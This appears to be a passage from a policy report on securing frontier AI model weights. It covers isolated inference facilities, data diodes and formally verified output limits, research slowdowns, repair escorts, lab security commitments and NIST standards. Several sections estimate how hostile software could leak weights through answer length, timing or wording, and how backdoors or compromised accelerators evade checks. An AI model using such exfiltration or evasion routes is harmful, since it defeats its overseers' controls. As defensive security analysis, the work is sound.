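The link carries data in only one direction, so the receiver can't acknowledge what arrived or request missing blocks. If staff sent a 1-terabyte model as a million blocks and the link lost one block in 10,000, about 100 blocks would be missing. Sending everything twice would cut the chance of missing any block to about 1 percent if the losses were independent. A good error-correcting code would do better with only 1,000 extra blocks.

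An SIDC needs one data diode to bring questions in and another to send answers out. Each diode carries data in only one direction, but an attacker could still send a malicious request through the first, take over the machine that runs the model, and send the weights out through the second. The facility therefore has to check and limit what passes through each diode.

### The path of one request

RAND divides an SIDC into partitions and uses formally verified protocols to pass data between them. One possible arrangement, which may differ from RAND's, has an intake area to receive questions, a model hall to answer them and a release area to send the answers out. One diode connects the intake to the model hall, another connects the model hall to the release area, and a third connects the intake directly to the release area.

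Before service starts, the lab brings in the encrypted weights on a drive, and two custodians each supply half of the key. A machine computes a fingerprint of the weights and compares it with one the lab recorded after training. This would expose a swapped or altered model, but not a backdoor introduced during training, because the fingerprint would still match. Staff then remove the loading equipment. Inference never changes the weights, so the hardware can block further writes to them.

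A user types a question at an approved terminal, which signs and encrypts it. The intake checks the signature, decrypts the question and rejects anything except plain text up to a fixed length. This keeps out strangers' requests and complicated files, which attackers often use to exploit bugs in the software that opens them. The intake sends the question to the model hall and a matching request number to the release area.

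The accelerators write an answer and then erase their working data, so that one user's question can't turn up in another user's answer. The answer then goes through a diode to the release area, which discards anything without a matching request number and cuts off answers that are too long. Hostile software in the model hall therefore can't send data out unprompted.

If answers are limited to 1,000 tokens at 17 bits each, an answer carries at most 17,000 bits. An attacker who controlled the model hall and could read every answer would need about 470 million answers to copy a 1-terabyte model. At 100,000 answers a day, that would take 13 years.

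Finally, the release area pads every answer to the same length, encrypts it for the user's terminal and sends it on a fixed schedule. Delay-tolerant service helps most at this step. Without the schedule, software in the model hall could signal to anyone watching the outgoing cable by varying when answers leave. If it could choose among 1,000 distinguishable delays, it could send about 10 bits with each answer, or a million bits a day.

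Sending the answers once an hour, in the order the questions arrived, would close this channel. Software could still hide a message in an answer's wording, but the spy would need a way to read the decrypted answer.

### What formal verification can prove

The release area's limit is useful only if no input can get past it. Testing can't establish this because a circuit with a 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying a billion a second would take 585 years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to show that a component meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do.

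The proof for a counter is short. Let b be the number of bits sent for the current request and N the limit. The circuit sends a bit only if b is less than N, and then adds 1 to b. A new request resets b to 0. The specification is that b never exceeds N.

At the start b is 0, so the specification holds. Suppose it holds before some later step. If the circuit sends a bit, b was less than N, so it can rise to at most N. If the circuit sends nothing, b stays the same or returns to 0. The specification therefore still holds after the step, and by induction it holds forever, whatever data the attacker chooses. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* argues more generally that a proof can rule out many attacks without anyone having to predict them.

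Engineers can already verify several kinds of component that an SIDC would need. SRI International (2025) lists microprocessors, encryption libraries and separation kernels among those now verified "almost routinely". A separation kernel is a small program that keeps the partitions on one computer apart. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites seL4, an operating system kernel whose proofs cover access control and the flow of information between programs.

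Proofs about software usually assume that the processor works as described. In *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, Athalye (2024) carried proofs for small security devices from an application's specification down to the circuits. This is close to what RAND's method calls for, though the work did not cover a data center.

Size is the main obstacle to proving software correct. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,000 lines of code. At that pace, a million lines would take 2,500 person-years. That estimate is optimistic because, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, the most rigorous methods became exponentially harder to apply as software grew more complicated. Removing functions from an SIDC therefore makes the remaining ones easier to prove correct.

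AI is reducing the effort that verification takes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist and a fleet of AI agents built a verified system of a kind that used to take expert teams years. A small, trusted program checks every proof, so the AI that writes the proofs doesn't have to be reliable. The paper concludes that verification at AI speed is both feasible and necessary for productive work. But its author is a formal-methods specialist and doesn't assume that other researchers would do as well.

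ARIA, a UK government research funding agency, wants to use AI to verify much larger systems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build inference software with machine-checked guarantees. One aim is to prevent failures that would let customers sharing a GPU see each other's data. An SIDC might eventually use such software, but Keystone has only just begun.

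Customers of ordinary AI services also have a reason to want these proofs. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that providers promise not to keep customers' data but offer no evidence that their software complies. In November 2026, the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests covered by such promises.

### What a proof leaves out

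The proof about the counter covers how many bits can leave, but not what they contain. It also assumes that hostile software can't reset the counter, so the request number should reach the release area without going through the model hall. The proof applies only to the circuit as designed, so it doesn't rule out that a spy could replace the chip or record its radio emissions.

Components that are each secure may be insecure when combined. When researchers analyzed the whole of SPDM, a standard that hardware devices use to authenticate each other, they found a critical attack that earlier proofs about its parts had not revealed. RAND's protocols between partitions would need the same kind of joint analysis.

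Most accelerators are too complicated to verify in full. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey, includes a case study of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design, but examines only the block that receives configuration requests. The survey describes reliable benchmarks and methods suited to accelerators as open problems. Data center GPUs are much larger than NVDLA, and their designs are secret.

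An SIDC could use unverified accelerators and still protect the weights if its designers relied on the verified gates around the model hall and assumed that attackers controlled the hall itself. This works less well against sabotage, because a compromised accelerator could change an answer without breaking any rule at the gates. The lab could run each question on chips from two manufacturers and compare the answers, but many mismatches would be harmless because different chips round numbers differently.

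No proof covers the model's judgment either, because nobody knows how to write a precise specification for good advice, let alone prove that a trillion weights meet it. The facility can show that it is running the model the lab loaded, but the lab still has to decide whether to trust that model.

### Whether someone could build one today

RAND says developers can build an SIDC now with proven technologies. This is plausible for many of its parts. Companies sell data diodes and shielded rooms, and verified kernels exist. The building could also be small, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

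A small site could realistically run with few people inside. At a rate of one failure an hour per 100,000 chips, a site with 100 chips would have a failure about every six weeks. With enough spare servers, staff could leave broken servers alone until a scheduled visit.

Comer and Young's custom equipment is harder to call "proven", because somebody would have to design, make and test it first. A simple gate is manageable, but a custom accelerator would take years, so an early SIDC would probably use commercial GPUs and inherit their flaws. Nobody appears to have tested all the parts together against a skilled attacker. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim seems to mean that work can start without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

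RAND's 2024 study was more pessimistic, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites it for the view that such protection could take many years. Both views can be right, because an SIDC leaves out most of what a lab does.

The largest gap in protection is the time before the weights arrive. The lab has to train the model somewhere else, probably over several months and in a building that falls short of SL5. A spy who copies the weights there doesn't need to attack the SIDC. The weights get SL5 protection only if the training site and every backup have it too. Users' questions and the model's answers never pass through the training site, so an SIDC could protect them even if the model had already leaked.

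### Uses that can tolerate the limits

RAND recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. An intelligence analyst could wait an hour for a long report, and might care more about keeping the question secret than about getting a fast answer. Emergency response is an odder choice if the service is slow and intermittent, because it would suit disaster planning but not ambulance dispatch.

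AI agents that depend on outside information would also be poorly suited to this kind of facility. If each exchange with the outside took an hour, an agent that needed 200 lookups would spend more than eight days on them. It could work faster if the lab loaded the reference material and tools into the facility beforehand.

Arms control is another possible use. An agreement that limits how countries use a model would require inspectors to monitor every copy, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests confining the weights to a few sites whose security another country can check. Inspectors would have less software to check in an SIDC than in an ordinary data center, but the owner would still have to prove that no other copy existed.

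The same idea could work on a smaller scale. Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that would run the model itself, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal connection for questions and answers. If someone managed to build one, it could replace the GPUs in the model hall.

### Why training and frequent updates don't fit

Training breaks most of the SIDC's rules. It changes the weights constantly, so the hardware can't block writing to them. Researchers adjust the code when a run goes wrong, so verifying one fixed program wouldn't help much. Large runs also need frequent repairs and thousands of accelerators that exchange data in both directions at high speed.

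Updating a model is easier than training one but still slow. In an ordinary cloud service, an engineer can switch to a new model by changing a setting. According to tianpan.co (2026), each new model on an isolated system becomes a signed release with its own security review and a record of everyone who handled it, and the security department may not approve a team's plan for monthly updates.

Testing the new model is also harder. Many evaluation programs send answers to another company's model for grading or download test questions while they run, and neither works without an internet connection. The lab would have to bring a grading model and the questions inside, or test the model before loading it and then confirm that it behaves the same on the SIDC's hardware.

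A new model with a different architecture may also need new software, and engineers would have to repeat any proofs the change affected. Keeping the gates separate from the model software would limit this work, because a gate that counts bits doesn't depend on which model produced them. Even so, if reviews took three months and the lab released a better model every three months, the SIDC would always be about one model behind.

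## What isolation costs in speed and flexibility

The SL5 rules would slow a lab's research, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much. Until the task force runs its planned productivity tests, the best way to estimate the slowdown is to work through how the draft's rules would affect a working day and add failure reports from ordinary data centers.

### A researcher's day

Before entering a Red Zone, a researcher would leave her phone, smartwatch and wireless headphones in a locker. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices and video conferencing there, so to call a colleague in another city she would have to walk to an unprotected room, where they couldn't discuss secret work. Her workstation has no internet connection, so to look up an error message she would need a computer outside the Red Zone or a copy of the documentation that the lab keeps inside. She also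 couldn't finish her work from home.

A new software package or dataset has to wait for screening. The lab can shorten the wait by screening popular packages in advance, but that won't help with newly released tools.

A researcher could do much of her coding as usual. The draft allows rapid prototyping in the outer network, and AI assistants can help there if the lab runs them on its own machines. Work that needs the weights would change most. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, so she can't type a few lines, look at the result and try something else. Each program has to be tested and signed before it runs there.

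The slowdown depends on how often she needs the weights. If a fifth of her work requires them and takes three times as long, her work as a whole takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 times as long, and her output falls by 29 percent. If the signing rule made all her work take three times as long, her output would fall by two-thirds.

### Interpretability and debugging

Isolation would probably hinder interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, the most. This research requires direct access to the weights, and each result suggests the next experiment. A researcher who runs 40 small experiments in an eight-hour day could run only four if each required two hours of testing and signing.

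A slow link out of the enclave would keep interpretability researchers from analyzing their data elsewhere. They often record activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token. A model with 100 layers and 16,384 activations per layer, at 2 bytes each, produces 3.3 megabytes per token. Over a 1-megabit-per-second link, the activations for a 1,000-token text would take more than seven hours to leave the enclave. Researchers would have to run the analysis inside and send out something small, such as a chart.

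A lab could approve a toolkit once and let researchers change its settings without a new signature. This would restore much of the lost speed, but more flexible settings would make the toolkit more like the interactive coding that the draft prohibits. Researchers could also develop their methods on a smaller model in the outer network, except when studying behavior that appears only in the largest models.

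Debugging a training run raises a similar problem, while an expensive cluster sits idle. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs that numerical errors interrupted 37 times. Engineers traced the errors to seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly become enormous, and the engineers had to work out which server held them.

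In a Weight Enclave, that investigation would go smoothly if the lab had already signed the right diagnostic tools. An engineer who needed a new tool would have to wait for approval. An emergency procedure for quick approval would help, but an attacker who could cause a fault might use it to get hostile code approved.

Isolation would hamper automated debugging much less. Meta's software collects data from every GPU and analyzes it in under five seconds, and it identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 deliberately induced failures. A signed version could do the same inside the enclave. The raw data would have to stay there because it can take up nearly a megabyte per GPU, and sending that much data from 100,000 GPUs to an outside specialist over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take about nine days.

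### Training across several sites

Large training runs already need more than one building. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several. Their system divides the GPUs into groups, each with its own copy of the model. After every step, which takes about 20 seconds, the groups combine their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight.

The SL5 draft limits each Weight Enclave to one facility and prohibits direct network links between enclaves, which is a problem for training across sites. It isn't clear whether neighboring buildings count as one facility, although the draft's rules on alarmed conduits mention connections between buildings. If neighboring buildings do count, a lab could train on 100,000 GPUs at one campus but couldn't combine campuses in different states.

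A model with 2 trillion weights has 4 terabytes of gradients at 16 bits each. Exchanging them every 20 seconds requires 1.6 terabits per second, which is 1.6 million times the speed of a 1-megabit-per-second link.

Thiergart and colleagues' idea of one exchange a day on physical media is meant for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Four terabytes fit easily on one drive, but at 20 seconds a step, each site would take 4,320 training steps a day. Its weights would have changed thousands of times before the drive arrived, making the gradients on it a poor guide to further adjustments. The sites would probably have to exchange the accumulated changes to their weights instead, and merge two models that had diverged. If they stopped after each day's training to wait for a seven-hour exchange, they would be idle 23 percent of the time.

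Dividing the work differently looks more promising. Generating attempts takes a lot of computing but doesn't change the weights, so one site could do all the learning while a second generated the attempts. The second site would use a copy of the weights that a courier replaced every day. Because the attempts are text, a 1-megabit-per-second link could carry 5 billion tokens a day, and the draft seems to allow this transfer if it goes through the outer network. The attempts would come from a model about a day out of date, which could make them less useful, and the lab would have a second copy of the weights to protect.

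This division wouldn't help with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Under the draft, a lab would need either one very large site or a new training method for that stage.

### How many repairs need an escort

Meta's 2024 figures are old but still often cited. The company reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). At eight GPUs per server, that is 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate of 2.3 for the newer job on about 32,000 GPUs.

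OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta are among the companies racing to build training clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators, according to *MCCL* (2026). At the newer rate, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 80 a day for a cluster of that size, or one every 18 minutes.

Failure counts also depend on what an operator calls a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a system called ByteRobust that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on only 9,600 GPUs. The system still kept training productive 97 percent of the time, so technicians can't have visited a server for every failure.

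About 60 percent of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list came from parts a technician might have to touch, such as memory, GPUs, drives and cables. The share that needed a visit was probably smaller, because one bad server can interrupt a job repeatedly and a firmware bug caused many of the drive failures. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that only 8 of 58 incidents (14 percent) required a new part during a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs. That cluster was small and old, so it is weak evidence about a frontier site.

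The estimates below assume that two escorts with SenL-5, the highest staff clearance, accompany each technician. They also assume that each visit takes three hours, including entry and inspection, and that each escort works 1,800 hours a year.

| Assumption for 100,000 GPUs | Visits a day | Escort hours a day | Escorts employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 interruptions, 14% need a visit | 4 | 24 | 5 |
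| 29 interruptions, 60% need a visit | 17 | 102 | 21 |
| 80 interruptions, 60% need a visit | 48 | 288 | 58 |

The middle row looks the most realistic. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM encountered hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. If those rates are for servers, 12,500 servers would have 8 to 21 failures a day.

Some faults need more than one visit. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes machines with over 100 replaceable parts, any of which could be at fault, and a diagnostic system that chooses the next repair partly based on what technicians have already tried. Many visits involve no new part. For example, a technician may have to open the server just to unplug a network card and put it back. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that this solved the problem in 63 percent of attempts with an operator's in-house card and 39 percent with a vendor's.

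Training doesn't have to wait for repairs, because operators can keep spare GPUs ready to take over. A lab could let broken servers accumulate and send in one crew a week. Each broken server would then wait three and a half days on average. At 17 failures a day, about 60 servers would be out of service at any time, or half a percent of the cluster. Failed network switches would need faster repair because each one can cut off many servers.

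Keeping people out may prevent some failures. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes Microsoft's Project Natick, which kept servers in a sealed underwater capsule for two years. Fewer than 1 percent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Possible reasons include the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people who might bump a machine or pull out a cable. AI servers run hotter and depend on each other more, so a sealed hall of them on land might not do as well.

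### Slower updates and fewer suppliers

Slow software approval could cost more than all the escorts. With Meta's older training method, every GPU stops when one fails, and recovery takes 10 minutes on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster trains 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised that to 80 percent by changing the software so that most of the cluster keeps working when a GPU fails. If security reviews delayed a change like that by a month, a lab with a cluster of that size would lose as much computing as 36,000 GPUs do in a month.

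Hardware problems also need software fixes. The operator in *From ASIC to Fleet* took 6 to 10 weeks to find and resolve each of two problems with its network card, even though it wrote the card's firmware itself. An SL5 lab would also need time to screen, test and sign each fix, and most labs would depend on a vendor to write it.

Security patches would also arrive late, for the same reasons. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say known but unpatched flaws are one of the most common ways attackers of every class get in. An air gap makes those flaws harder to reach, but an intruder already inside could use them. Rushing to install a patch is also risky, because the patch is itself software from outside.

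An isolated lab would also find it harder to rely on vendors for repairs. *SIGMA* (2025), a report on a cluster of newly introduced AI accelerators, found that how quickly broken machines returned depended mainly on the outside service schedule. At an SL5 site, the vendor's engineer would also need an escort. *DumpsterCluster* gives the alternatives as building in-house repair skills or replacing more parts.

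Thiergart and colleagues want labs to use several suppliers where feasible. That is realistic for cables and network encryptors, but few companies make accelerators suitable for frontier training. If only one offered the required security features, the lab would have little bargaining power and might have to pass up a faster chip from a competitor.

### Who could still work there

Nearly half of the full-time graduate students in US natural science and engineering programs are foreign-born, according to *Recruiting and Clearing Personnel with Foreign Ties*, which cites the National Science Foundation. This suggests that a citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the talent that AI labs compete for, though the figure doesn't show exactly how many people, because some foreign-born students are US citizens.

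The SL5 draft has no citizenship rule, but US government laboratories offer a partial model for screening foreign staff. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* explains that non-US citizens who need access to certain sensitive but unclassified topics must pass a review before they start. A private lab could require a similar review, though a foreign intelligence service that planned years ahead could choose recruits who would pass.

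The draft's rules on foreign contacts, second jobs and travel would deter some people who could qualify. A researcher with offers from several labs might choose one that lets her work from home.

### Protecting what researchers know

Weights can stay behind a slow link, but researchers leave work each day knowing the lab's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore created a separate set of five security levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They identified 44 routes of attack. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including getting an employee to reveal them in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their experts considered human spying the most serious threat.

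The main defense is strict compartmentalization. At the fourth level, the lab would separate compartments with encryption, review social media posts and publications, and require staff to take vacations so that colleagues could notice anything odd in their absence. At the fifth level, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Remote work on protected methods would end, and staff would face travel restrictions and perhaps live on site.

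Separating teams into compartments hinders research because good ideas often combine work from different teams. Ten teams can form 45 pairs, but if the lab puts them into five compartments of two teams each, only five of those pairs can talk freely. AI tools make it harder to keep teams isolated, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might reveal one team's secrets to another.

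Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that security is likely to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. Their conclusion draws on 20 experts, only one of whom they list under AI research, so it is better evidence of what security specialists expect than of how researchers would cope.

A lab can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. It could also concentrate on protecting methods that will stay valuable for years, because others give an advantage for only weeks. Strict rules for everything would slow the whole lab to protect many ideas that competitors will soon discover anyway.

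### What it would cost in money

Nevo estimates that a public-private program to build full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, but much of that could be the cost of building any large data center, since OpenAI's ordinary Stargate site in Abilene is a $32 billion project.

Escorts are cheap compared with lost computing. Twenty-one escorts at $250,000 a year each would cost about $5 million a year. At $4 million for every 72 GPUs, the racks for 100,000 GPUs would cost more than $5 billion, so losing 1 percent of their computing over a four-year life would waste about $14 million a year.

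The essay *Take SCIFs, it’s dangerous to go alone* argues that secure rooms provide a lot of security for little money, with upkeep and inconvenience as the main drawbacks. It gives no figures and is about rooms where outside auditors could examine a model. A room that an auditor visits for a few weeks is much less of a burden than one where hundreds of researchers work every day.

| Cost | Figure | Evidence |
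|---|---|---|
| Interruptions at an ordinary site | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | Measurement by Salpekar and colleagues |
| Escorts for 100,000 GPUs | 5 to 58 people | Calculation from failure reports and assumed visit times |
| Full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Estimate by Nevo, without a breakdown |
| Lost research productivity | Unknown | No published measurement |

### Reducing the burden

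The most useful compromise, which the draft already makes, is to apply the strictest rules only to the Weight Enclaves so that most experiments don't have to wait for signatures.

Automated research could help too, since a lab can run thousands of AI agents inside the boundary. As agents take over more of the work, the inconvenience to people matters less. But agents also tend to program by running a command, reading the result and trying again, so the ban on interactive coding beside the weights would slow them too. A faster way to test and sign code would help the lab greatly, provided attackers couldn't fool it.

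Nevo, like the task force, favors preparing now and activating the strictest measures only if they become necessary. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay for labs' chief information security officers, adds that waiting to prepare would hurt productivity more, because engineers would have to use whatever the security team put together in a hurry. It suggests trying an air-gapped network in a new office for employees who like working from home. This trial would affect few people and show the lab which tools they missed.

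### Would tight security cost a lab its lead?

A lab that worked at 80 percent of its rivals' speed would fall 2.4 months behind in a year. Its competitors would have better products, attract its researchers and earn more money for chips. Nevo, who supports SL5, accepts that a company would be at a disadvantage if it invested heavily in security while its rivals did not. Anthropic has made a similar argument about slowing down alone to reduce catastrophic risks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

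Slowing one lab might not protect the country's lead. If a careful lab fell behind a careless one, a foreign state could steal the best model from the careless lab instead.

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign state, and a single theft would erase the whole lead. Security that slows the lab by 2.4 months a year is then worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft would otherwise be above 40 percent. If better tools cut the slowdown to 5 percent, or 0.6 months a year, the threshold falls to 10 percent. These thresholds apply only if the security stops every theft. If it stopped only half, both would double.

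The calculation also treats a month lost to slow work as equal to a month lost to theft, which probably understates the harm from theft, because a lab can relax rules that prove too strict but can't get stolen weights back. Stolen methods could also help a rival with every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones partly because of better methods, despite reportedly using a tenth of the computing power. They caution that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out earlier research, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

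Some of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a war. The company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, so it has too little reason to pay for protection.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security is necessary against the most capable states and that it is expensive. They disagreed about whether it is worth the expense for a particular lab. The case for strict isolation is weak while a lab earns most of its money from public products and its rivals are close behind, but it would grow stronger as models take over research inside the company. Requiring isolation at all leading US labs would remove much of the disadvantage of adopting it first, though foreign developers could still move faster.

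## Standards, commitments and current practice

A lab that tightens its security alone risks losing ground to its rivals. Anthropic built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around this problem, separating what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's written policy used to be stricter. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Since version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic has argued that if careful labs pause alone, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on December 2.

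### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic introduced its baseline protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. It designed the security measures among them to protect model weights from non-state attackers. These measures include limits on outgoing data, a formal process for changing systems, control over the software on employees' computers, and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions.

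The policy links security to what a model can do.

| Model capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replaces scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
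| Automates AI research or doubles the pace of AI progress | Research into defenses against the best-resourced attackers; logs of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders with full access |

Anthropic's own plan names no RAND level, so any attempt to match ASL-3 to one would be guesswork.

Anthropic's recommendation for automated research looks too weak for its stated goal. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights wouldn't make even top-tier states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it expects roughly SL4 to be enough. But RAND's SL4 covers only a leading state's standard operations, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for its top-priority ones. Anthropic adds that security should match the strongest plausible attacker, which could mean going beyond SL4.

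It makes an exception for attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety agreement, from whom labs would no longer need to protect their weights. That seems optimistic, since a state can sign an agreement and keep spying.

Anthropic has also promised to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But labs keep much of their security secret, so it isn't clear how Anthropic would know.

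On October 19, 2026, Anthropic added a goal for the physical security of data centers to its roadmap, because it is building more of its own data centers and running more of its work on bare-metal servers, which run without a cloud provider's software layer. It has not announced a shielded or isolated site.

One of Anthropic's two "moonshot" security projects has produced a working prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have exposed one rare, harmless glitch. Such checks could help reveal a swapped or altered model, but they don't stop anyone from copying the weights.

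### How much outsiders can check

According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic also wants developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. A reviewer can judge whether a developer's argument makes sense, but someone has to attack the developer's defenses to find out whether they work.

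Secrecy limits what the public can learn but is less of an obstacle to spies, because Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no common standard to report against, so ranking them by how well they protect weights is difficult. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a mix of government catalogs, commercial audit standards and RAND's own security levels. Two labs could follow recognized standards and still protect their weights very differently.

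Frameworks also change quickly. Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He criticized OpenAI for making no concrete security commitments, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. He was judging version 2 of each company's framework, so his criticism is not good evidence of what either company promises in late 2026.

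### Where ordinary data center standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis helps explain why a lab can pass ordinary audits and still be easy to steal from. It covers data centers that one company owns and uses to train frontier models, and it examines widely used standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, as well as several from NIST.

Most of these standards assume that a defender can watch traffic entering and leaving the building. But in a training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators inside the data hall, at speeds that may make ordinary monitoring impossible. The links between accelerators also have no built-in points where security software could inspect the traffic.

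Existing standards also don't cover checkpoints well enough. These are the copies of a model that a lab saves during training so it can recover from a failure. A 90-day run that saved one every hour would produce 2,160 copies, and the later ones would be nearly as valuable as the finished model. The foundation recommends guarding checkpoint storage as strictly as the systems with the most powerful access rights. A lab could also delete old checkpoints promptly.

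Another gap is the management network, which administrators use to control servers remotely. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can restart it, change its settings and install firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that these controllers run independently of the server's operating system, and that malicious firmware can survive even a complete reinstallation. Someone who took over the management network could reach every server in the hall. The foundation therefore wants operators to isolate this network and give it their highest level of protection.

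Responding to an attack is also expensive. At the rack prices used earlier, the hardware for 100,000 GPUs costs about $3.8 million per day over a four-year life. A security team that wants to disconnect the cluster over an ambiguous alarm has to justify that loss, so a lab should decide in advance who can order a shutdown.

Ordinary standards require so little control of emissions that a data center can probably pass an audit without anyone measuring what its racks radiate. A customer therefore learns little from a certificate about the leaks that shielding is meant to stop.

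Mitch and colleagues checked five sets of standards and guidance for the 126 security measures that RAND had listed for SL2 through SL4. They found no detailed standard for several of the measures, including monitoring who interacts with weights, vetting investors, and having a lab's own testers repeatedly try to steal the weights. The comparison doesn't cover the gaps that SL5 would add.

### NIST's draft and other standards in progress

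NIST's draft, SP 800-239, is the most developed official document on AI data center security. It comes from NIST's computer security staff and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact for AI developers on testing and standards. The draft compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies where that guidance needs to change.

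The draft lists threats and gives basic recommendations, but it doesn't set security levels or specify what an operator would need to stop a particular attacker. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests to models, requiring a person to approve critical actions, and continually checking every user and device instead of trusting those inside the network. These measures make sense for almost any AI data center, but a lab preparing for SL5 would need much more.

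Guo and Tomlinson mention air gaps only in passing, saying that a data center sometimes needs one to keep training data uncontaminated and legally compliant. They also note that high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. They discuss side channels mainly as a risk between customers who share hardware.

The NIST draft is far from SL5 in how it treats training across several sites. It describes Microsoft's network of dedicated fiber-optic cables, which lets distant data centers train a model together, and warns that attackers could intercept the traffic. NIST tries to make this common practice safer, whereas the SL5 task force's standard would prohibit such direct links between Weight Enclaves.

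NIST released the draft in July and set a comment deadline of September 25, 2026. As of early December, it does not appear to have published a revised or final version.

NIST's July workshop agenda lists talks on two other standards, one by Tomlinson on CAISI's "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" and one by Jair Aguirre of RAND on a "RAND SL3 Standard". Neither text appears to be public, so it is too early to say what either would require.

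An SL3 standard could still be very useful. If it follows RAND's definition, it would cover crime syndicates and insiders, who threaten far more companies than top-priority state operations do. A lab could probably meet it without building a new kind of data center, and many of its controls would also be needed at SL5.

Speed is a problem for all official standards. Mitch and colleagues warn that NIST's careful process may not keep up with AI development. NIST has started a pilot program to release very early drafts, but a rushed standard could lock in methods before anyone knows which ones work.

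### What help the government could give

An SL5 lab can hire guards and order shielding. It also needs searches of intelligence files, which it can't run itself, and a team with a foreign state's attack tools, which is hard to hire.

**Threat intelligence.** A government agency may know that a foreign service has found a flaw in a particular network switch. Mitch and colleagues' interviewees complained that official warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. The study suggests making one agency the labs' main contact and issuing short unclassified summaries that contain the warning but hide its source.

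Giving some of a lab's staff security clearances would allow agencies to share more, but the cleared staff could have trouble using what they learn. For example, a security chief who learned of a backdoor in 5,000 switches may be unable to tell uncleared engineers why they have to replace them all, and would need a SCIF even to discuss it with other cleared staff. Unclassified summaries would often be more useful.

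Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government help AI labs screen staff, as it already does for transportation workers. Nevo cites nuclear plants as another precedent and adds that stricter screening may require exceptions to employment law. Government help would fill one of the largest gaps in private vetting and would cost little compared with a new building.

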